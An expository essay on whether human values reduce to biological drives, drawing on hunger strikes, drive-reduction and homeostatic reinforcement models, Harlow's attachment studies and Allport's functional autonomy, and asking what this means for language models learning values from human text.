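# Do Human Values Reduce to Biological Drives, and Can They Be Learned from Human Text?

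## What it would mean for values to reduce to drives

The reduction of values to drives is the thesis that what people care about, such as honesty or freedom, is nothing more than the innate mechanisms that make them seek things such as food, warmth and company. Psychologists and philosophers have long debated this thesis, often by asking whether people are fundamentally selfish. The debate now also has practical importance because companies build AI systems from language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text. Much of that text is people writing about what they want, admire and resent, but the models have no bodies. Anyone who hopes that such a model can learn human values from human writing has to assume something, even if only implicitly, about how much those values depend on the body.

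### Needs, drives, rewards, preferences and values

A need is a condition an organism must meet to stay alive or function, whether or not it feels anything. A drive is an innate motivational mechanism that makes some states rewarding or unpleasant without prior learning. Thirst is a drive, but it does not always track the need for water. For example, an old man may need water badly without feeling thirsty. Drives can also be social, as when a baby cries for company before anyone could have taught it that company is good.

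A primary reward is a signal from innate brain circuitry that reinforces behaviour, making an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. The sweetness of a ripe apple is a primary reward. A banknote also reinforces behaviour, but only in someone who has learned what it buys.

Preferences and values, by contrast, are ways of judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Somebody may prefer tea to coffee today and coffee to tea tomorrow. A value is a lasting, general goal or standard by which a person judges actions and outcomes, and honesty is the usual example. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), which explains the survey's questions on values, notes that honesty can be relevant at work, in sport, in politics or among friends. Values are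 more general than norms and attitudes, which usually concern a particular act or object.

In *Understanding values* (2022), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes that values are tied to feelings, that each person ranks them by importance, and that this ranking guides action when they conflict. He adds that people rarely notice their values in everyday decisions. A customer who values honesty returns extra change without thinking about it. But if a friend with a bad haircut asks for her opinion, she will notice that she also values kindness, because an honest answer might hurt the friend.

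### Four claims under one name

People who say that values reduce to drives can mean at least four things:

1. Origin: every value has a causal history in evolved drives.
2. Motivation: every value moves a person only through some drive.
3. Content: one can restate what a value is about in terms of drives, without loss.
4. Justification: a value is worth having only because it serves needs.

Each claim covers all values, so one clear exception refutes it. Someone can accept any of these claims and still reject the next on the list.

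The origin of a desire is distinct from what it motivates a person to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its discussion of psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately pursue only their own welfare. Suppose a soldier wants to save his comrades, but would never have come to want this if helping others had not coincided with some benefit to himself in the past. His desire is still to save them, and its history does not turn it into a desire for his own benefit.

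To get from the origin claim to the motivation claim, a theorist must also assume that acquired motives lack functional autonomy, Gordon Allport's term for a motive's persistence after the drive it grew from has stopped supporting it. Slote (1964) identified this premise in *An empirical basis for psychological egoism*, drawing on learning theorists such as Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner. In their theories, a person starts with a few unlearned drives (Slote's examples are hunger, thirst, sleep, elimination and sex) and acquires every other motive from these through reinforcement. The theorists also deny that the acquired motives have functional autonomy. One could in principle test this denial by cutting the link between an acquired desire and the person's own welfare and watching whether the desire fades. The Stanford entry on egoism reports that evidence for such fading "has not been forthcoming".

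The motivation claim is broader than egoism, though, and harder to refute. A drive need not be selfish, although Slote described the drives in these theories as basically selfish. If human beings have an innate drive to protect their children, then a mother who runs into the road after her son acts from a drive and also acts for his sake. The claim's plausibility therefore depends partly on how many social drives there are. With only a short list of bodily drives, the claim is bold and probably false. If a theorist adds a new drive whenever some value resists explanation, the claim becomes trivially true. To be informative, it needs a list of drives drawn up in advance, with evidence for each drive that is independent of the value it is supposed to explain.

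The content claim can be false even if the motivation claim is true. For example, two young men might both be motivated only by a wish for their neighbours' approval. One grows up in a pacifist sect and refuses military service on principle, while the other grows up in a garrison town and volunteers. They share a drive but hold opposed values. "He seeks approval" describes each man accurately but leaves out what they disagree about.

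The content claim and the justification claim can each hold without the other. Consider a man who values only bodily comfort and lights a fire in a house that is already warm enough to keep him healthy. The content claim holds fully for him, because his value is only about the pleasant sensation of heat. But the fire serves no need. If his comfort is still worth something because pleasure is good in itself, then serving needs is not the only thing that can make a value worth having. Conversely, honesty is not about food or shelter, yet a philosopher might argue that it is worth having only because honest groups feed and shelter their members better.

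Much of the public argument about biology and morality conflates these claims. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed in 1975 that philosophers should give up ethics for a time so that it could be "biologicized". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, moral philosophers tend to reply that they mainly want to know what justifies a moral principle, not what causes moral behaviour. Both can be right, because Wilson's programme concerns the origin of morality and the philosophers' question concerns its justification, and the gap between "is" and "ought" separates the two.

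In Schwartz's theory, biological needs are only part of the explanation for human values. He distinguishes ten basic values, including security, benevolence, power and self-direction. He suggests that they are likely to be universal because they help people cope with three requirements of existence: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. Food and sleep are not on his list, though hedonism and security come close. The theory aims to explain why people have such values at all, which makes it similar to the origin claim, but it doesn't commit him to any of the other three claims.

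### The hunger striker

In 1981 Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, and nine other republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death because the British government would not recognise their status. Few cases set a value so directly against a need. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, gives an average survival time of two to three months for a person of normal weight who takes fluids but no solid food, so a striker who drinks water has weeks in which to change his mind. Someone who also refuses fluids dies within about a week.

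The prisoners' strike is consistent with the origin claim. Loyalty to comrades, resentment of unfair treatment and concern for standing in a group all plausibly grew out of social drives that humans evolved. The claim is modest, and most scientifically minded people would accept it without knowing about the strike.

The motivation claim is harder to defend. None of the drives that Slote gives as examples favours refusing food. On the theory he describes, the political motive would have to keep drawing its strength from bodily drives while the striker starves, and it is hard to see how it could. A defender of the claim can appeal to social drives, and has some support from doctors. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991), which sets out the profession's ethical rules, warns in its current version that peer pressure may be a factor, especially in collective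 strikes, and tells physicians to talk to strikers in private. But the same rules assume that some strikers will continue without that pressure. They even provide for a prisoner who is revived against his instructions, regains his mental faculties and says again that he means to fast. Social drives may still move him, since a man can fear the contempt of comrades who are not in the room. What a striker says late in a fast is also not always good evidence of what he values, because prolonged fasting can cause confusion and delusions. The case is strong evidence against a motivation claim that rests on bodily drives alone, but it does not refute one that includes social drives.

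The hunger striker is much better evidence against the content claim. He values recognition of his status, and even a full description of his hunger, his blood sugar and his longing for his comrades' respect would leave out that demand. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a related point about well-being from the economist Amartya Sen, that a person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state and differ in that the one who fasts chose it. The prisoner would eat if the government gave way, but if it did not, a drug that stopped his hunger and made him feel admired would give him no reason to end the strike. The rules for doctors follow the same logic. The World Medical Association says that hunger strikers rarely wish to die, though some are prepared to, and it allows physicians to set aside a striker's advance refusal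 of treatment if the situation in which he made it has changed radically since he lost competence, which would presumably include the government giving way while he is unconscious.

Whether the justification claim is plausible depends on whose needs count. If only the striker's own needs count, his political commitment becomes worthless as soon as it starts to kill him. Most people would reject that conclusion, including many who think his cause is bad. If the needs of everyone affected count, a defender can say that political recognition is worth dying for only when it leads to better lives for other prisoners or for a whole population. That position is reasonable, but the medical profession does not seem to hold it in any simple form. Under its rules, doing good to a patient does not necessarily mean prolonging life at all costs, and doctors may not force-feed a mentally competent striker.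 These rules are evidence of what one profession has agreed on, but they don't prove that the profession is right. A defender could still reply that doctors who respect refusals best serve patients' needs in the long run.

### What natural selection favoured and what people want

Human motives are different from natural selection, the process that built them. When people confuse the two, it can seem strange that natural selection produced an animal able to starve itself for a cause.

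Natural selection spreads heritable features that lead to more copies of themselves. A feature can do this by helping its bearer reproduce or by helping the bearer's relatives, who are likelier than strangers to carry the same feature. Biologists call the combined measure of these effects inclusive fitness. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) insist that inclusive fitness explains how human mental mechanisms came to exist, not what those mechanisms aim at. They call individual organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Their example is a woman who salts her eggs. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases her fitness. They ask instead what mechanism, if any, makes humans like salt, and how it fitted the body's requirements and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the ice-age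 epoch in which much of human evolution took place. Where evolved mechanisms do involve goals, they are most likely goals like "stay warm" or "protect your infant".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented the same idea to a wider public in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He notes that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms. He explains this by the order in which learning and planning evolved. Animals learned by reinforcement for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal can find an apple delicious, but it cannot foresee that sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, that the fat will carry it through winter, and that surviving winter will let it mate in spring. So selection favoured brains that found immediate things rewarding if, in that environment,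 those things tended to go with having descendants later. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. As a result, people have many separate desires, for sweetness, sex, children, status, play and learning, which they pursue whether or not any offspring follow.

Tooby and Cosmides think that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. Yudkowsky thinks that a creature with reproduction as its single conscious aim is possible in principle, but that selection never produced one because it modifies existing designs piecemeal and cannot start again. They agree that actual people do not have this goal, and the popularity of contraception is good evidence for that, since it is hard to reconcile with a general wish to leave as many descendants as possible. This evidence does not establish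 how many innate desires there are. Yudkowsky's list of evolved rewards includes eating, sex, discovering important truths and arguing persuasively, but he offers no experiments to show that the last two are innate.

"It all comes down to reproduction" is therefore at most a claim about where values come from. A father who sits up all night with a feverish child has no hidden motive concerning his genes, and he would do the same for an adopted child. A particular value may be even less closely tied to fitness, because selection is not the only source of traits. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some features spread by chance and that others are by-products, like the oxygen plants give off during photosynthesis. So a value can stem from evolved drives without ever having helped anyone reproduce. This makes the hunger striker much less puzzling, because attachments and resentments that served people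 well enough on average, in small groups, can lead one prisoner to die without children.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model has no such ancestry. Developers make one in two main stages.

In pretraining they assemble a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave it:

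penalty = −log p

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and one that gave it one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Human values enter this process because they help predict text. If a shopkeeper in a story discovers that her assistant has been lying to her, what she says next depends on how people feel about liars. But the procedure does not favor good conduct, because letters in the collection count in the same way whether a swindler or a saint wrote them.

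After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models pick the better of two answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its scores as a reward. They reward results that a computer can check too, such as a program that passes its tests. In each case the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers borrowed the word "reward" from psychology, where rewards also make behaviour more likely, but here the reward is a number that software computes and isn't based on a bodily state such as thirst or cold.

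Value learning refers to methods for inferring what people value from evidence, so that an AI system's values don't have to be written in by hand. The evidence may be choices, ratings or written statements, and one common method is to ask people to compare two answers. What counts as success depends on what "human values" means. In *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*, an online discussion among people interested in AI safety, one participant says that some researchers use the phrase to mean everything a person wants. He thinks most people mean what someone would say if asked about their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. If a smoker sincerely says that health matters most to him, his desire for a cigarette counts as one of his values only under the first definition.

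Hospitality illustrates the chain from need to drive to value to text to model. A traveller in a northern winter will die without warmth. Cold hurts him, and the sight of him distresses the people whose door he knocks on. Over generations, their community comes to believe that no one should turn a guest away, and teaches this to children who have never been in danger from the cold. Some of them write it into sagas, sermons and letters. A developer trains a model on this writing, and it predicts that other characters will call a host heartless if he bars his door in a snowstorm. If the origin claim alone is true, it may matter little that the model has never been cold, since the children learned the value without being cold either. If the motivation claim is true, the children had social drives that the teaching could build on. The model lacks these, so whatever makes it act hospitably will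 have to come from somewhere else.

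## How bodily needs produce motivation

The chain from a freezing traveller to a rule of hospitality begins with a bodily need. In the 1940s and 1950s, the dominant explanation of how such needs lead to action was Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory.

### Hull's drive-reduction theory

Hull set out drive-reduction theory in 1943. An animal that goes without food, water or air enters a state of tension, felt as hunger, thirst or breathlessness, that pushes it to act. Any action that lowers the tension becomes more likely the next time the same tension arises. For example, a hungry rat steps on a lever by accident, gets a food pellet and becomes a little less hungry. The next time it is hungry, it will press the lever sooner. *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, a paper on physical activity, notes that Hull considered this relief, rather than pleasure, the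 main reinforcer.

Hull also separated what an animal has learned from how badly it needs something. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* gives his formula, which in plain words is:

strength of response = strength of habit × drive

A rat that is well trained to press a lever but has just eaten has almost no drive, so the product of drive and habit is close to zero and the rat doesn't press. A starving rat that has never seen a lever won't press either, because it has plenty of drive but no habit.

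The theory needs only a few drives because learning produces the other motives from them. In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) described how his fellow psychologists applied it to affection. On their account, a baby comes to want its mother because she is there when its hunger, thirst or pain stops. Love is then a secondary drive, like the wish for money, based on a short list of bodily drives much like the one Slote gave. If this account were right, the motivation claim about values would be true in its strongest form.

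### Reward as a shrinking distance

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gives Hull's idea a modern mathematical form by combining it with reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent can learn from rewards. That theory normally takes the rewards as given, but Keramati and Gutkin derive them from the state of the body.

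They represent this state as a point in a space with one axis for each variable that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar. A second point, the set point, marks the ideal state. The drive D is the distance between the two points, and the reward of any outcome is the amount by which it shrinks that distance:

reward = D before − D after

Consider an animal that regulates only water and sugar, each with a set point of 100. Its water now stands at 80 and its sugar at 90. If D is ordinary straight-line distance, then

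D = √(20² + 10²) = 22.4

Suppose that each drink adds 10 to the animal's water and does nothing for its sugar.

| | Water | Sugar | Drive D | Reward of the drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 90 | 22.4 | |
| After one drink | 90 | 90 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| After two drinks | 100 | 90 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| After three drinks | 110 | 90 | 14.1 | −4.1 |

(The rewards are calculated from the unrounded distances.) The same quantity of water gives a reward of 8.2 on the first drink and 4.1 on the second, but a punishment on the third, because the third drink takes the animal past its set point for water. The distance of 10 that remains after two drinks is a shortage of sugar, which water can't fix.

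Other needs also change how rewarding a drink is. If the animal's sugar had started at 70, the first drink would have lowered D from 36.1 to 31.6, for a reward of only 4.4. Keramati and Gutkin relate this effect to experiments in which one need suppresses interest in another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

Straight-line distance has a flaw, though. If the animal's sugar is already at 100, every drink up to the set point is worth exactly 10, however thirsty the animal is. Real animals work harder when they are more deprived. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general formula:

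D = (the sum of each deviation raised to the power n)^(1/m)

Setting both n and m to 2 gives straight-line distance, but they recommend making n larger than m and m larger than 1. With n = 4, m = 2 and sugar at 100, the first drink is worth 300 and the second 100.

One might worry that an animal with such rewards would make itself thirsty on purpose, so as to enjoy drinking afterwards. Keramati and Gutkin answer this with a short proof. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which the animal discounts each further step into the future. Each reward is the difference between two successive drives, so when the animal adds up its discounted rewards along a path that ends at the set point, most of the terms combine:

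total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Here D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The animal cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives low. If a man refuses water all morning in order to enjoy it at lunch, he loses reward as his thirst grows and gains it back when he drinks, but the loss counts for more because it comes sooner. Without discounting, the loss and the gain would cancel exactly, and his total would be the same as if he had sipped steadily all morning.

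The theory also explains why animals act before any deficit appears, which Hull's version could not. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated animal that learned from reductions in D came to do the same.

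Keramati and Gutkin nevertheless claim less for their theory than Hull's followers did for his. They restrict it to rewards for which the body has a regulatory system, and say it does not yet cover social rewards or novelty. They also concede that parents sometimes sacrifice themselves. Later work has applied the theory to a narrow range of needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to diet.

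### Saccharin, puzzles and cloth mothers

Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. If Hull was right, a hungry rat gains nothing from it and should soon stop working for it. In 1950 the psychologists F. D. Sheffield and T. B. Roby reported that hungry rats went on working for it. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* describes a later study in which rats that had eaten pressed a bar for saccharin about as often as rats that had not. Since the water in a saccharin solution might have been the reward, other experimenters mixed the saccharin with kaolin, a clay, and made dry pellets. Their rats ran down a runway for these pellets 250 times with no sign of losing interest.

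Keramati and Gutkin reply that the rats are making a mistake. An animal can't wait for digestion to find out whether a mouthful was worth eating, so it estimates from taste and smell how much the food will reduce its drive, and saccharin makes that estimate too high. Some good evidence supports this. Thirsty animals learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth, but not one that delivers the same amount straight to the stomach. *Conditioned Hypoglycemia*, a 1971 thesis, reports that drinking saccharin alone lowers blood sugar, apparently because the body has learned to prepare for sugar when it tastes sweetness. The reaction disappears after long access to saccharin but not after long access to glucose. *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food* (Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2012) reports that sweetness without calories still creates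 a preference, but reinforces behaviour much more weakly than sucrose and, unlike sucrose, does not make animals respond more over time.

This explanation fits the rats with the clay pellets poorly, because 250 trials should be enough to correct a mistaken estimate. Keramati and Gutkin allow that evolution as well as learning may have fixed the link between taste and nutrition. But if sweetness stays rewarding whatever follows it, it is a primary reward that doesn't depend on reducing any need.

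Another result poses a different problem for Hull. According to *Ingestive Classics*, a publication of the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, rats with unlimited chow learned a 96 percent preference for a flavour that came with carbohydrate infused into the stomach. These rats had almost no deficit to reduce. They would still get slightly hungry between meals, as a defender of Hull could point out, but it is hard to believe that such slight hunger explains so strong a preference.

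Curiosity was a second problem for Hull's theory. Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would learn to take apart a mechanical puzzle without food or any other reward. Two were still working at a six-part puzzle after ten hours. Robert Butler shut monkeys in a dimly lit box and found that they would open its door hour after hour just to look outside. Infants in Harlow's laboratory explored too, one of them just as persistently at three days old, in its first half-hour of testing. Hull's defenders could say that grown monkeys have learned that exploring tends to lead to food, but that doesn't explain the infants' behavior. People also do strenuous things that satisfy no simple bodily need. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* gives the example of mountain climbing.

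*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes evidence from brain stimulation against the idea that drives are unpleasant tensions. Electrical current at certain sites in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, makes a well-fed rat eat. If the current works by creating hunger, and hunger is a tension that animals want to end, the rat should work to turn it off. Instead, rats work to turn it on. Most researchers now think of motivation mainly as attraction to incentives, although bodily needs still affect how strong that attraction is.

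Harlow's best-known experiment tested the claim that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. He separated eight newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each two artificial ones, one made of wire mesh and the other a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Both were warm. For four of the infants only the cloth mother gave milk, and for the other four only the wire mother did. If Hull's theory were right, each infant would have become attached to whichever mother fed it.

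In *Love in Infant Monkeys*, Harlow (1959) reports that both groups spent far more time on the cloth mother over 165 days. Infants that fed from the wire mother became less responsive to her as they grew, although they should have become more attached to her if feeding produced love. Milk intake and weight gain did not differ between the groups, so neither could explain the preference. When Harlow put a moving toy bear in their cages, infants in both groups ran to the cloth mother. He then took four of the eight infants, one at a time, into a strange room for three minutes. With the cloth mother present, they explored and came back to her, and their scores for crying, rocking and crouching were half as high as without her. The wire mother calmed none of them. In another test, the first four infants could open a small door to look at something, and they opened it no more often to see the wire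 mother than to see an empty box.

Harlow also argued from how long attachment lasts. Psychologists had repeatedly shown that a signal for food loses its attraction fairly quickly once the food stops coming, but a child's love for its mother does not fade when she stops feeding it. Harlow's monkeys still preferred the cloth mother about six months after he had taken it away.

The groups were small, and softness may not be the whole explanation. A cloth mother is also easier to cling to than a wire one, and Harlow suspected that clinging mattered as well as contact. He raised four other monkeys without an artificial mother, then gave them both a cloth and a wire one at about eight months. At first they screamed and kept away. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother, roughly half as much as monkeys that had had a cloth mother from birth. In 1958 Harlow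 had no doubt that they had come to love her, but a year later he concluded that the early deprivation had left them unable to form a lasting bond. So contact seems to be rewarding without teaching, while the strength of an infant's attachment to a particular mother depends on when it meets her.

This evidence counts against Hull's short list of drives and his claim that all other motives get their force from that list. It doesn't count against drives in general, because comfort from contact is itself an innate reward. Infant monkeys may well have evolved to cling because clinging kept them fed and safe, but they don't have to learn to cling by being fed.

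### A longer list of drives

The natural reply is to add the missing drives. In the best-known attempt, the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed seven emotional systems: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. PANIC is the distress of a young animal separated from its mother, and SEEKING covers exploration and the pursuit of rewards in general. This list accounts for both the puzzle-solving monkeys and the clinging infants.

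Panksepp placed these systems in old parts of the brain, below the cortex, that humans share with other mammals. Much of his evidence came from electrical stimulation through electrodes. Current at one site makes an animal attack and at another makes it flee, and the behaviour is organised, not just a twitch. Animals also work to turn some of these currents on and others off, which suggests that the sites do more than control muscles. Young rats that have lost their cortex still play, so at least the basic urge to play doesn't depend on anything the cortex has learned.

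Berridge reports that other neuroscientists dispute what such experiments show. Joseph LeDoux, known for tracing fear in the brains of rats, now thinks he was wrong to speak of a fear system. He holds that emotions are conscious feelings and that the best evidence of them is what people say they feel. He accepts that rats detect threats and defend themselves, but doesn't think anyone can establish whether they are afraid. Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that a growling dog is angry, because she thinks dogs lack the concepts from which people construct anger.

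Berridge answers that people can also react emotionally without any feeling they can report. In one study, researchers showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to see consciously, and their ratings of their own mood did not change. But thirsty participants who had been shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink and offered to pay more for it, while angry faces had the opposite effect. Berridge also accuses LeDoux of a double standard, since nobody has proof of what another adult feels either.

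LeDoux's objection matters less than it seems to for whether values reduce to drives. A drive can motivate behaviour whether or not the animal has a conscious feeling, so LeDoux's threat circuits could still count as a drive. Barrett's view is more of a problem for Panksepp. If people build emotions like anger out of concepts, there is no particular reason to expect each emotion to have its own innate circuit, and Panksepp's list of seven might reflect psychologists' vocabulary more than the organisation of the brain.

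Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, avoids some of this difficulty by not matching drives to words. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and they send the learning subsystem the rewards and other signals it learns from. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem contains many drives, including hunger, pain and the social drives that underlie love, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness. He accepts the motivation claim in full, holding that every human motivation ultimately comes from this subsystem.

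One difficulty is that circuits fixed by genes cannot contain modern concepts. An essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, whose author is sympathetic to Byrnes, gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents "colleague" or "scientist", so something else has to trigger the shame.

Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as crying or getting goosebumps. The circuit keeps its connections to neurons whose activity helps the prediction, and its other connections weaken. A baby laughs when it senses slight danger but is basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this laughter can later respond to more abstract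 mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke at the expense of one's boss. An innate reaction can thus become attached to an idea that genes could not have specified.

The essay cites several findings that are consistent with this account. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect complicated innate machinery. In young songbirds, certain neurons respond according to whether a note comes closer to the song the bird learned from its tutor, and these error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These kinds send signals to different parts of the fly's learning centre, which suggests that even a small brain can use many separate teaching signals.

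The evidence is much better for the general division than for the details. The variety of cell types shows that these regions are complex, but many of the cells could control breathing or body temperature and have nothing to do with loyalty. The songbird shows that a learned standard can produce an internal reward, which is an important part of Byrnes's theory, but it doesn't establish that people have Thought Assessors. The essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" and suggests that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects. Byrnes points out that some psychopaths can answer questions about honour correctly without caring about it. We would expect this if their social drives were weak, but differences in upbringing could also contribute.

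### What would justify adding a drive

Lengthening the list brings back the risk of making the motivation claim trivial. Suppose a woman spends her weekends repairing church organs without pay. A theorist could say she has an organ-repairing drive. If she carries on during a famine, the theorist can say the drive is strong, and if she takes up gardening instead, that it has weakened. Nothing she does could count against this theory, so it explains nothing about her.

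The mathematical version can be abused in the same way. To explain why people overeat rich food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T to the reward, which depends on how tasty the food is and not on need. They show that, for a suitable formula for D, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nourishment in the food. Suppose D is the square of the deviation, an animal is already at its set point of 100, and a meal adds 10. Eating it would bring a reward of −100. A bonus of 200 turns this into +100, but so would a set point of 110 with no bonus. Someone who only watches the animal eat therefore can't tell whether it eats for pleasure or to reduce a drive with a higher set point. Telling the two apart would require evidence about the set point that doesn't come from the eating.

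Three kinds of evidence could justify adding a new drive, and the most direct comes from neural circuits. If researchers can find neurons that become active when an animal lacks something, make the animal search for it when stimulated, and stop the search when silenced, then the drive is more than a name for the behaviour. The desire for company meets this standard fairly well. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice meet again. Isolated mice therefore behave somewhat like thirsty animals, and the homeostatic theory might one day cover at least this social reward. But showing that a brain region is active during a behaviour isn't enough to establish a drive, because learning could have shaped that activity.

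Infant behaviour also provides evidence that some drives are innate, because newborns have had little time to learn. Harlow's monkeys clung to cloth when they were one day old, and human newborns seem to pay special attention to faces. But a drive's absence in infancy is weak evidence that it is learned, since sexual desire is innate and appears years after birth.

Comparison with other species can also help show whether a motive is a product of local custom, especially when animals that grow up in very different conditions show the same pattern. Young chimpanzees cling to soft things much as monkeys do, and human children are often attached to a particular blanket. This makes it much less likely that the comfort of contact comes from local custom. Comparison helps less with values such as honour or freedom of speech, which no other species is known to have.

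Contact comfort has passed all of these tests that researchers have so far been able to apply, and loneliness has good support from studies in mice. Curiosity is harder to classify. It appears very early in monkeys, which is strong evidence that something innate is involved, but nobody is sure whether it comes from a specific circuit in the steering subsystem or from the way the cortex learns. More recently, *Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body* proposed bodily movement as a primary drive. This proposal would gain support if preventing an animal from moving produced a growing urge that movement then relieved, even when moving brought no food, company or novelty.

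There is no comparable evidence for an innate drive towards honesty or political recognition. A defender of the motivation claim should therefore explain these values with a few social drives that have independent support, and accept that the explanation might fail. For example, if people kept valuing honesty when it brought them no approval, company or relief from guilt, that would be a serious problem for this explanation.

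The success of the distance formula does not show that values reduce to bodily needs. In *Where Does Value Come From?* (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield observe that reinforcement learning usually relies on someone outside the agent to define the reward, but animals have no such person. They suggest that animals compare their current internal state with a desired one and try to reduce the distance between them along several dimensions. This is close to what Keramati and Gutkin propose, but a desired state is a more flexible idea than a biological set point. A pianist who wants to play a sonata without mistakes and gets from ten mistakes down to four has reduced a distance, just as a thirsty animal does by drinking. But her body did not set her target, as it sets the target for water, and the formula does not settle whether her ambition, once acquired, still depends on any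 drive.

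## How learned values grow out of drives, and whether they become independent

A pianist isn't born wanting to play a sonata without mistakes. The simplest explanation of how she comes to want this is pairing, in which a neutral thing gains value because it repeatedly occurs with something already rewarding.

### How a neutral thing acquires value

Suppose a boy's grandmother keeps biscuits in a blue tin. The tin means nothing to him at first, but after a few visits he is pleased as soon as he sees it. A short rule describes this kind of learning:

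V becomes V + a(r − V)

Here V is what the tin is worth to the boy, and r is the reward that follows when he encounters it. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how much a single experience changes V. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward he got and the reward he expected.

Let a be 0.5 and let a biscuit be worth 1. After three visits with biscuits, the grandmother starts keeping buttons in the tin.

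| Visit | What is in the tin | Reward r | V afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | | | 0 |
| 1 | Biscuits | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Biscuits | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Biscuits | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | Buttons | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5 | Buttons | 0 | 0.22 |
| 6 | Buttons | 0 | 0.11 |

After n disappointments, the tin keeps only a fraction (1 − a)ⁿ of its value. Slower learning only delays this loss. With a = 0.01, the tin loses half its value after 69 disappointments. So the tin's value still depends on the biscuits. If honesty got its value in the same way, that value would need some further support to last a lifetime.

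Learned values are more durable in real animals than the rule and the table suggest. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, notes that when experimenters stop rewarding an animal and later pair the same signal with a primary reward again, the old value can return immediately. He concludes that the animal had learned only that the signal was worthless in that place or at that time. But restoring the value still takes a primary reward, so it isn't independent.

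### Allport's sailor

Allport argued in 1937 that adult motives have functional autonomy, meaning that they no longer depend on the drives they grew from. One of his examples is a former sailor who may first have grown fond of the sea while earning his living there, when it was only a way to feed himself. He is now a rich banker, and he still longs for the sea.

Allport's example is weaker than it looks because, under the update rule, V changes only when the person encounters the thing he values. The banker never goes back to sea, so no disappointing voyage lowers his V, and it stays where it was when he left the ship. Borrowed value would therefore produce the same longing that Allport describes. A better case would be a man who sails every summer for thirty years without pay or admiration and is as keen at the end as at the start. Even then, we would have to rule out that sailing gives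 him novelty or exercise, which may be primary rewards.

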